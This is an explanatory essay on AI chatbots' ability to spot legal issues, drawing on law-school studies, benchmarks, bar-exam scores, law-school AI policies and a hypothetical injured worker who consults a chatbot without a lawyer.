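After the trial, the researchers replayed five conversations in which GPT-4 had done badly, and had six newer OpenAI models each write the next reply three times. The researchers marked these replies out of 5. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by an average of 2.0 points and GPT-4.5 beat it by 1.9, but the reasoning model o1 beat it by only 0.6 and o1-mini did worse than GPT-4. The test was small, and far stronger models have come out since. But the researchers had picked conversations that should have made GPT-4 easy to beat. Teachers should therefore retest an old exercise before switching it to a new model.

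Students liked SmartTest, but more of them preferred feedback from a tutor. Of the 55 who answered a survey, 42 picked instant feedback as one of its most appealing features. When 33 of them ranked ways of getting feedback, 17 ranked a tutor's comments first, even though these would arrive a day or more later, and 9 ranked SmartTest first. If the alternative was no exercise at all, 35 of 46 wanted SmartTest.

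### Professors judge the answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, had a much better result. The researchers recruited sixteen contracts professors from fourteen American law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about a case or statute, ten about a doctrine, ten about a hypothetical set of facts and ten about policy.

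Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research if possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at a similar length. NotebookLM draws on documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook.

In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. When choosing between an AI answer and a colleague's, they picked the AI's about 75 per cent of the time, and all sixteen preferred the AI overall. On average they flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers and 12 per cent of their colleagues' as likely to harm a student's learning.

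The professors' results varied widely. The judges flagged one professor's answers only 1 per cent of the time and another's nearly 40 per cent. The best professor did about as well as the AI, so the AI seems to have matched a very good teacher working quickly and beaten the typical one. Style explained only part of the judges' preference for the AI's answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

The models are part of the reason. SmartTest ran on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model about two years newer. Salinas and colleagues later had another language model rank more systems, after checking that its choices matched the professors'. An older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, came last among the AI systems but still ahead of the human instructors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its reasoning stage than without it. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked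 below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SmartTest also had a harder job than Gemini. It had to work out what a student had misunderstood, hold back the answer and follow a sequence of steps throughout a conversation, while Gemini only had to answer one question in about 90 words.

The error rates also measure different things. Alimardani and Jane counted a conversation as faulty if any reply in it was faulty, whereas the professors judged each answer separately. If every reply had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of containing an error, about 30 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. The different counting methods therefore explain some of the gap between 46 per cent and 3.5 per cent.

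Finally, the contracts questions usually named the topic. In one, an aunt promises to pay her nephew what he earns at his part-time job if he quits it to study. The question then asks whether they have a contract "supported by consideration". Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A law school exam would more likely describe only what the aunt and nephew did. Naming the doctrine is the same kind of cue that led GPT-4 to a good answer about the house fire.

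SmartTest's scenarios also gave a lot away. One asked whether a defendant could rely on self-defence against a murder charge, so the student did not have to think of that defence.

Two of the 40 contracts questions came closer to issue spotting, because they rested on a misunderstanding that a good answer had to point out. The AI answers beat the professors' on these too. But two questions are weak evidence of whether Gemini could guide a student through a long story with many unlabelled issues.

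### Did anyone learn to spot issues?

Neither study measured learning. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the contracts study, says that how to use such tools to improve learning is still an open question, and that he is not calling for wholesale adoption. A good answer can even get in the way of learning. Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* points out that a professor may hold back a clean answer to make the student reason. Comparing finished answers does not capture the value of doing so.

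Outside law, *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a general admission test for American graduate schools. Students disputed about 11 per cent of one model's answers to the mathematics practice problems they attempted, though the students may have been wrong in some of those cases. The result shows that an AI tutor can work, but the GRE doesn't test the ability to find the legal questions in a story, so it doesn't show that an AI tutor would work for this skill.

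To teach issue spotting, a chatbot would have to give the student a story with no hints, wait for a full answer and only then say what was missing. SmartTest did something like the last step, pointing out gaps in replies as long as 270 words, probably because it had an answer guide showing what a complete reply contained. A teacher who lists the issues in Petra's fall could have a chatbot check students' answers against the list, much as an AI grader uses a rubric.

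That list takes work, however. Alimardani and Jane sometimes revised the format of a prompt more than 20 times before a class, and they warn that a tutoring chatbot may add to teachers' workload in small and medium-sized courses. They also had to narrow some questions so that fewer answers could be right. This made the exercises less useful, because part of an issue-spotter's value is that a student may find a good argument the teacher didn't expect.

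### Students who missed the AI's mistakes

If students will use chatbots anyway, a teacher might ask them to find fault with what the chatbot writes. Alimardani tried a similar assignment in an elective on law and emerging technologies. The University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale* summarises his findings, published in February 2025. Students wrote a submission to government on the legal and ethical implications of self-driving vehicles. They were trained in responsible use of AI, and could use it if they reflected critically on how they had done so and backed up its claims with credible sources.

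Many students used it well, to refine arguments or condense complicated material, but a considerable number ignored the instructions. Some cited academic sources that did not exist, and others cited real papers for claims the papers did not make. Alimardani needed hours to find some of these problems and suspects that other teachers have missed similar ones.

Alimardani calls the cause "verification drift". A student starts out knowing that she must check the chatbot's work, but its confident, polished prose gradually leads her to think she doesn't need to. The study did not compare trained students with untrained ones, so it shows that the training wasn't enough but not how much it helped. He recommends that teachers give continuing feedback and show students real examples of misleading AI output.

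Students who let a false citation through are unlikely to notice a missing issue, which is harder to check for. A teacher could test this by giving every student the same AI answer, chosen in advance, which would also make the exercise fairer and easier to mark. GPT-4's answer about Abe's driveway would suit a property class, because it omits the rule about third persons and the teacher could count how many students noticed. Students would have to do the exercise under supervision, because at home they could ask a stronger model to find the gap.

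### Berkeley's ban and the alternatives

In May 2026, UC Berkeley's law school adopted one of the strictest AI policies at a leading American law school. LexBlog's *What Berkeley Law’s AI policy prohibits, and what it allows* reproduces the rule. Students may not use AI to conceive, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work for credit, and may not use it at all in exams. For papers, they may use it only to find sources such as cases and statutes, and they may not upload course materials to it.

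UC Berkeley Law School's ban on most AI use covers 1,120 students but exempts courses that teach the use of AI in legal practice, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). The ban replaced more lenient rules from 2023. A growing number of law schools have adopted similar bans, according to a Law.com report carried in UCLA Faculty Association's *AI Ban at Berkeley Law* (2026).

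Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley professor who helped write the policy, compares AI to a calculator, which nobody would give to a second grader who is still learning arithmetic (TaxProf Blog's *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026)). He argues that students should learn the basic skills first, and the policy acknowledges that future lawyers may need to use AI fluently. Students may still use AI as a tutor outside their assignments (Semafor's *UC Berkeley bans AI use for law students*). Early use of Gemini did no measurable harm in the 2026 Minnesota trial, but this doesn't refute Hoofnagle, because the trial lasted three hours and students were told how to use the tool.

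The ban on uploading may matter less than it seems. NotebookLM did slightly worse with the contracts casebook than Gemini did without it, and o3 gained nothing from 70,000 words of class notes at Maryland. A student who uploaded nothing but broke the rest of the rule might still get a very good essay from a chatbot.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Daily Journal's *Berkeley Law School adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* quotes Daniel Linna of Northwestern University, who predicts that the school will enforce the rule unfairly and argues that schools should change how they teach instead. In the Wollongong exam, none of the tutors suspected the AI papers, which supports his doubts about detection. A rule that mostly restrains honest students is especially harmful when grades are curved, because if some students hand in chatbot essays worth an A, others who wrote their own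 essays will get lower grades for the same work.

The University of Chicago has a narrower rule. It bans AI in exams and any use that amounts to plagiarism, but allows grammar correction and some limited help. Both schools therefore ban AI in exams, where they can supervise students. Take-home exams are unsupervised, so banning AI in them has the same enforcement problem as banning it in essays.

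A supervised closed-book exam tests memory as well as analysis. A professor could make memory matter less by handing out the rules, as the NextGen bar exam does for some questions, but students could then infer the issues from the handout unless it covered the whole course.

Oral exams are harder to fake. An examiner can ask why Owen's break matters, or change a fact and see whether the student notices what follows. But examining 100 students for 20 minutes each takes more than 33 hours, and the examiner can't grade blind. Northwestern professors are exploring AI simulations in which students practise oral argument, negotiation and answering questions in class. These would let students practise thinking aloud without taking up the professor's time, but they wouldn't solve the problem of grading.

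### Does asking for analysis still keep chatbots out?

The first ChatGPT was better at reciting rules than at applying them, so professors could protect an exam by setting questions that needed analysis instead of recall. That was reasonable advice in 2023, but it no longer works against models like o3 and GPT-5. In the contracts study, professors did little better against Gemini on analysis than on recall. Gemini beat them 77 per cent of the time on questions about cases and statutes, and 74 per cent on hypotheticals.

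Models can still fail on questions about recent or obscure law, but such questions give only limited protection because a student can often paste in the missing case or statute. Professors also cannot rely on a model missing an issue by chance, since a student at home can run the question several times and combine the answers.

Analytical questions are still worth setting. In a supervised exam, a story with unlabelled issues tests whether students can spot the issues themselves, which a list of definitions doesn't.

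### The July 2026 bar scores

In September 2026, NCBE (2026) announced that the average July score on the multiple-choice part of the older bar exam had fallen to 140.7 out of 200, from 142.4 a year earlier. The fall seemed to be a sign that AI was harming students' learning. NCBE adjusts scores for the difficulty of each exam, so harder questions should not explain the fall.

Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor who follows bar results, told Reuters that the drop in July MBE scores would fuel speculation about two causes. One is that students rely too heavily on AI, which might leave them without basic knowledge. The other is that law schools grant extra exam time more generously than bar examiners do, so some graduates may struggle with the bar's time limits. He cautioned that it was too early to tell, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. The post's headline also notes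 that this group had better admission test scores and college grades than the previous one, so a weaker intake is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the fall depends on the comparison year. The Bar Examiner (2025) lists the July averages from 2021 to 2025 as 140.4, 140.3, 140.5, 141.8 and 142.4. The 2025 average was the highest since 2013, excluding the disrupted exams of 2020 (NCBE, 2025). The 2026 average is slightly above those of 2021 to 2023, and the drop from 2025 is about a tenth of the standard deviation of candidates' scores.

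The timing doesn't fit a simple story about AI either. Most first-time takers in July 2025 had probably started law school in autumn 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, so they had a chatbot available for nearly their whole degree. Their results were still a twelve-year high. AI could have affected the class of 2026, which had better models and may have used them more, but the scores alone cannot separate that effect from other differences between the two groups.

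A change in who took the exam is also unlikely to be the cause. Ten jurisdictions switched from the older exam to the NextGen version in 2026, but NCBE calculates that the averages over time are nearly identical with or without them. The share of candidates likely to be repeating the exam rose only from about 23 to 24 per cent.

Some states' results look much worse. Georgia's pass rate fell from 73.3 to 64 per cent (Law360 Pulse's *Georgia's July Bar Exam Pass Rate Drops to 64%*). In California, fewer than half of the candidates passed, the lowest overall rate since 2018, and some law professors there blamed over-reliance on AI, among other causes (Sky News Arabia's *هل الذكاء الاصطناعي السبب.. رسوب نصف المتقدمين لامتحان مزاولة المحاماة بكاليفورنيا*, or "Is AI the reason?"). But a fall of 1.7 points in the average score would normally lower a pass rate by about four percentage points at most,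 so more than half of Georgia's drop must come from something else, such as who sat the exam there or how they did on the written answers.

Even if AI did lower the scores, they would be weak evidence about issue spotting, because they come from multiple-choice questions. A better test would give students who learned under different AI rules questions that don't name the issues, and compare their answers. Berkeley may eventually provide part of that comparison. The students who entered in autumn 2026 will be the first to spend a full three-year degree under its ban, and they should take the bar exam in 2029.

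## What do these limits mean for lawyers and their clients?

When a chatbot misses a legal issue, a lawyer can often correct the answer by spotting the issue herself and asking about it. A person without a lawyer usually can't, because he doesn't know the issue exists, and the answer may look complete.

In its comment on the competence rule for lawyers, the American Bar Association writes that perhaps the most fundamental legal skill is determining "what kind of legal problems a situation may involve" (reprinted in Bennett, Gunnarsson and Kisicki, 2023, *Annotated Model Rules of Professional Conduct*). Some courts have put the same words into their own rules (e.g. Kansas Judicial Branch, *1.1 Competence*). The association adds that competent work includes inquiring into the facts as well as the law. Law school exams leave out that inquiry because the professor supplies every fact that matters,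 whereas in practice the client chooses what to mention.

### The same injury, with and without a lawyer

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker named Rosa hurts her back when the brake on a pallet truck fails. Her manager tells her to take sick leave. That evening she asks a chatbot, "I hurt my back at work. Can my boss make me use my sick days?"

In most American states, two other issues probably matter more to Rosa than the sick days. Workers' compensation is an insurance scheme that pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, but she could lose the money if she reports the injury too late. The scheme usually stops her from suing her employer, but she may still be able to sue the company that made or serviced the truck.

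A recent chatbot would probably raise workers' compensation, because Rosa was injured at work. But she never mentioned a truck, so even a model that found every issue in a professor's story would miss the claim over the truck unless it asked how the accident happened.

A lawyer would ask the client for more facts. She could then give the chatbot a much better question, such as whether an employee can sue the maker of a truck with a faulty brake. That question names the issue, and naming the issue improved GPT-4's answers in the Stetson tests, though they were not always right. She could also notice a wrong answer.

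### Sorting questions by area of law

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tested models on real questions from laypeople. Of its 17 issue-spotting tasks, 16 use posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. The model reads a post and says whether it concerns a particular area of law. In one post, the writer lives on support from social services, which has asked for a year of bank records, and the model has to say whether the post is about public benefits.

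In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 averaged 82.9 on the issue-spotting tasks, compared with 60.9 for GPT-3.5 and 58.1 for Anthropic's Claude-1. A model that gave the same answer to every post would score 50. GPT-4 scored over 95 per cent on immigration, traffic and estates (wills and inheritance), but only 70.6 per cent on torts. This may be because posts in the first three areas often contain telltale words such as "visa" or "speeding ticket", while a tort can involve almost any kind of harm.

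Sorting posts is much easier than spotting issues in an open question. The prompt names the area of law, so the model only has to confirm or reject it, and a random guess would be right half the time. Labelling a post correctly is also only a small part of the analysis. A model could correctly file Rosa's post under employment law without taking the truck into account.

Guha and colleagues note that lawyers use "issue" both for an area of law and for a specific legal question that the facts raise. The forum tasks test whether a model can recognise the area, while law exams mostly test whether it can identify the specific question. GPT-4 could therefore score well on immigration posts and still fail, a year later, to notice the rule that decided the dispute over Abe's driveway.

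### Five chatbots and a junior lawyer

Rahul Hemrajani of the National Law School of India compared five chatbots with a lawyer in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*. The models were available in April 2024 and are now far out of date. The lawyer was a litigator with one year's experience, who had six hours for each task. The chatbots and the litigator all worked on the case of a customer who found an insect in her drink.

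Fifty law students rated the work for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that one of the writers was human. Judging by the published percentages, only about 33 of them rated each answer.

| Task | Highest rated | The lawyer's place | Raters who thought the lawyer's work was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | Claude 3 | Last | 27% |
| Drafting a complaint | Claude 3 | Close behind Claude 3 | 61% |
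| Advising the client by email | GPT-4 | Last | 48% |
| Finding relevant cases | The lawyer | First | 36% |
| Writing a judgment | Claude 3 | Behind the chatbots on most measures | 24% |

The task in the first row was only to summarise a case file that already set out the customer's legal grounds. Nobody had to work out that she had a claim, so the chatbots' striking result doesn't show that they can spot legal issues, the skill early ChatGPT lacked.

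The raters mostly faulted the lawyer for being too brief and leaving out evidence and statutory provisions, although some praised the summary for framing the issues in the order the statute required. Hemrajani suggests the students may have come to expect more detail after reading the chatbots' longer summaries. One junior lawyer also poorly represents the profession as a whole.

On the research task, by contrast, every case the chatbots offered was either invented or inapplicable to the facts. Hemrajani thinks the models had seen little Indian case law in training.

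One summary, by Meta's Llama 2, had both kinds of fault. Raters said it made up evidence that the customer had complained on the hotel's website and failed to identify all the issues. They could spot the missing issues because they had the case file, but a client with only the summary would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Do exam scores predict work on real cases?

Models that do well on exams also tend to do well on real cases, at least when somebody has prepared the case for them. Across the models Han and colleagues tested, scores on exam questions and on Chinese cases had a correlation of .82. The correlation is partly due to the wide range of models, from a small Llama model that did badly on both to GPT-5.5, which did well on both.

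Among strong models, exam scores were a poorer guide to performance on the cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came fifth on the exams but thirteenth on the cases when a language model scored the answers. Practising lawyers, who marked ten case answers from each model, ranked it third. The exams were mostly American and the cases Chinese, so a difference in rank may have little to do with the gap between exams and practice.

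For issue spotting, the larger problem is that the researchers condensed each case into a short background and named the issue. A client's file includes irrelevant emails, lacks some documents and does not identify the issue. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes the same criticism of legal benchmarks in general, which tend to assume that a lawyer has prepared the input. It reports that no controlled study has yet measured, across several areas of law, how much worse models do when given the facts as a person without a lawyer would describe them. It also warns that the best model on lawyers' questions may not be the best on laypeople's.

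### Does the chatbot ask?

People without legal training may leave out the facts that matter most, as Rosa left out the truck. If a chatbot answers straight away, its answer may not apply to their case.

*LexPilot* (2026), a study of consultations about Chinese civil cases, tested whether ten models could tell a complete description from one that needed follow-up questions. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, but none reached 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5 at most. Asking too many questions annoys users, but it is safer than judging too early, which can mislead them.

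A model that asks a client questions may still misunderstand what the answers mean in law. For *DLawBench*, 26 models interviewed simulated clients whose accounts differed from a court record that the models couldn't see, and then wrote memos. Some memos covered many of the facts but put them under the wrong legal theory. In the low-scoring consultations that *PLawBench* analysed, models also often failed to ask for evidence to support the client's key facts.

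The most direct study of laypeople's problems is an American one, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 65 court cases in which judges found that somebody had practised law without a licence. The cases involved immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. The researchers rewrote each victim's situation in the first person and added prompts asking for help that only a lawyer may give. They collected 26,910 responses from 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. An automatic classifier found legal advice in 58.4 per cent of the responses, and newer models gave it more readily than older ones.

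Four attorneys then each read ten conversations in their own field, all with popular commercial chatbots. They found much of the advice incomplete or misleading, and some of it dangerous. They worried more about the chatbots failing to ask for essential facts while inviting users to rely on their answers than about invented citations, which are lawyers' usual complaint. In the immigration cases, the chatbots had too little information about the person's circumstances and goals, and muddled the options for getting legal status. Some of the steps they suggested would have made the migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

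Forty conversations are a small sample, and the attorneys did not read answers by human lawyers for comparison. The conversations were also scripted, so a real user might have volunteered a missing fact at the second or third turn. Still, the complaint is what Rosa's case would lead us to expect.

When a question leaves out a relevant fact, a model can at least state what it is assuming. Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager and walking out counts as a resignation. It began by saying it would assume that the user was in California. A reader in Ohio can correct that assumption only if the model states it.

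### Invented cases and missing issues

Professional bodies have focused on the need for lawyers to check what the chatbot wrote. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers that they remain fully responsible for client work whether or not they used AI, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*. The Alabama bar agrees and says that AI creates no new ethical duties, but that existing ones such as competence and supervision apply to its use. Its opinion also covers tools that act on a lawyer's behalf, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

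The New York State Bar Association's guidance is more detailed. Its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, run to 96 pages and include separate guidelines on competence and on verifying AI-assisted work. Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that one aim is to ensure that humans still make legal decisions. A committee of the New York City bar wants national rules on AI and has concluded that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" (Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*).

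Florida has the most concrete requirement. A lawyer who signs a pleading there now vouches that she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. The requirement is a good way to catch invented cases.

The same check won't reveal a missing issue. Suppose a chatbot drafts Rosa's workers' compensation claim and cites only real cases, all correctly. The lawyer could verify every line, sign the draft and still miss a possible claim against the truck's manufacturer, because the draft doesn't mention it.

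To find the omission, she has to go back to Rosa's account and ask what each fact could mean in law, starting with why the truck didn't stop. Students in the Minnesota trial finished legal tasks faster with GPT-4, but a lawyer who rereads the whole file to look for gaps loses some of the time saved. Asking the chatbot again is quicker and sometimes works, because its answers vary. But a model may also miss the same issue every time, so agreement between several answers is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. A lawyer at the start of a case also has no complete list of issues, like a grader's rubric, to check the draft against.

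The new guidance on citations doesn't cover omissions, but the competence rule does. Bennett and colleagues' list of failures of legal knowledge includes a 1986 Washington case in which a lawyer handling a divorce never asked about the husband's military pension. In a 1997 Florida case, a lawyer failed to name an insurance company as a defendant before time ran out. A lawyer who misses Rosa's second claim today could not escape responsibility by blaming a chatbot.

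### When there is no lawyer to blame

Rosa has fewer protections if she relies on the chatbot alone. American states let anybody give general legal information, but only lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. A client whose lawyer does this badly can sue for malpractice or complain to the bar. Escher and colleagues explain that somebody who took bad advice from a nonlawyer generally can't sue for malpractice. Some of the harm, such as a missed deadline in a deportation case, may be impossible to undo.

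A court is now considering whether a chatbot can practise law. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

How much legal advice a chatbot gives also depends on its developer's choices. In 2023, Anthropic's published principles instructed its chatbot to prefer answers that least gave the impression of specific legal advice, and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, released under the older approach, gave far less legal advice in the audit than Claude Fable 5, released after the change.

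The best argument for the newer approach is that many people can't afford a lawyer, so the alternative to a chatbot's advice is often none. If the chatbot tells Rosa to report her injury this week, that advice could be worth more to her than the claim it missed. This seems right, but nobody has shown how often chatbot advice helps in this way. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of people bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50 per cent above its earlier average, but that doesn't show they are getting better results. Escher and colleagues also cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse outcomes, though their cases may have been weaker to begin with.

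Rosa could improve her chances without knowing any law if she thought to tell the chatbot the whole story of the accident and ask what else it needs to know. The first ChatGPT models often told people in her position to see a lawyer. That was frustrating advice for anyone who couldn't pay for one, but a legal aid clinic would probably have asked about the truck. The audit found that newer chatbots recommend seeing a lawyer less often.
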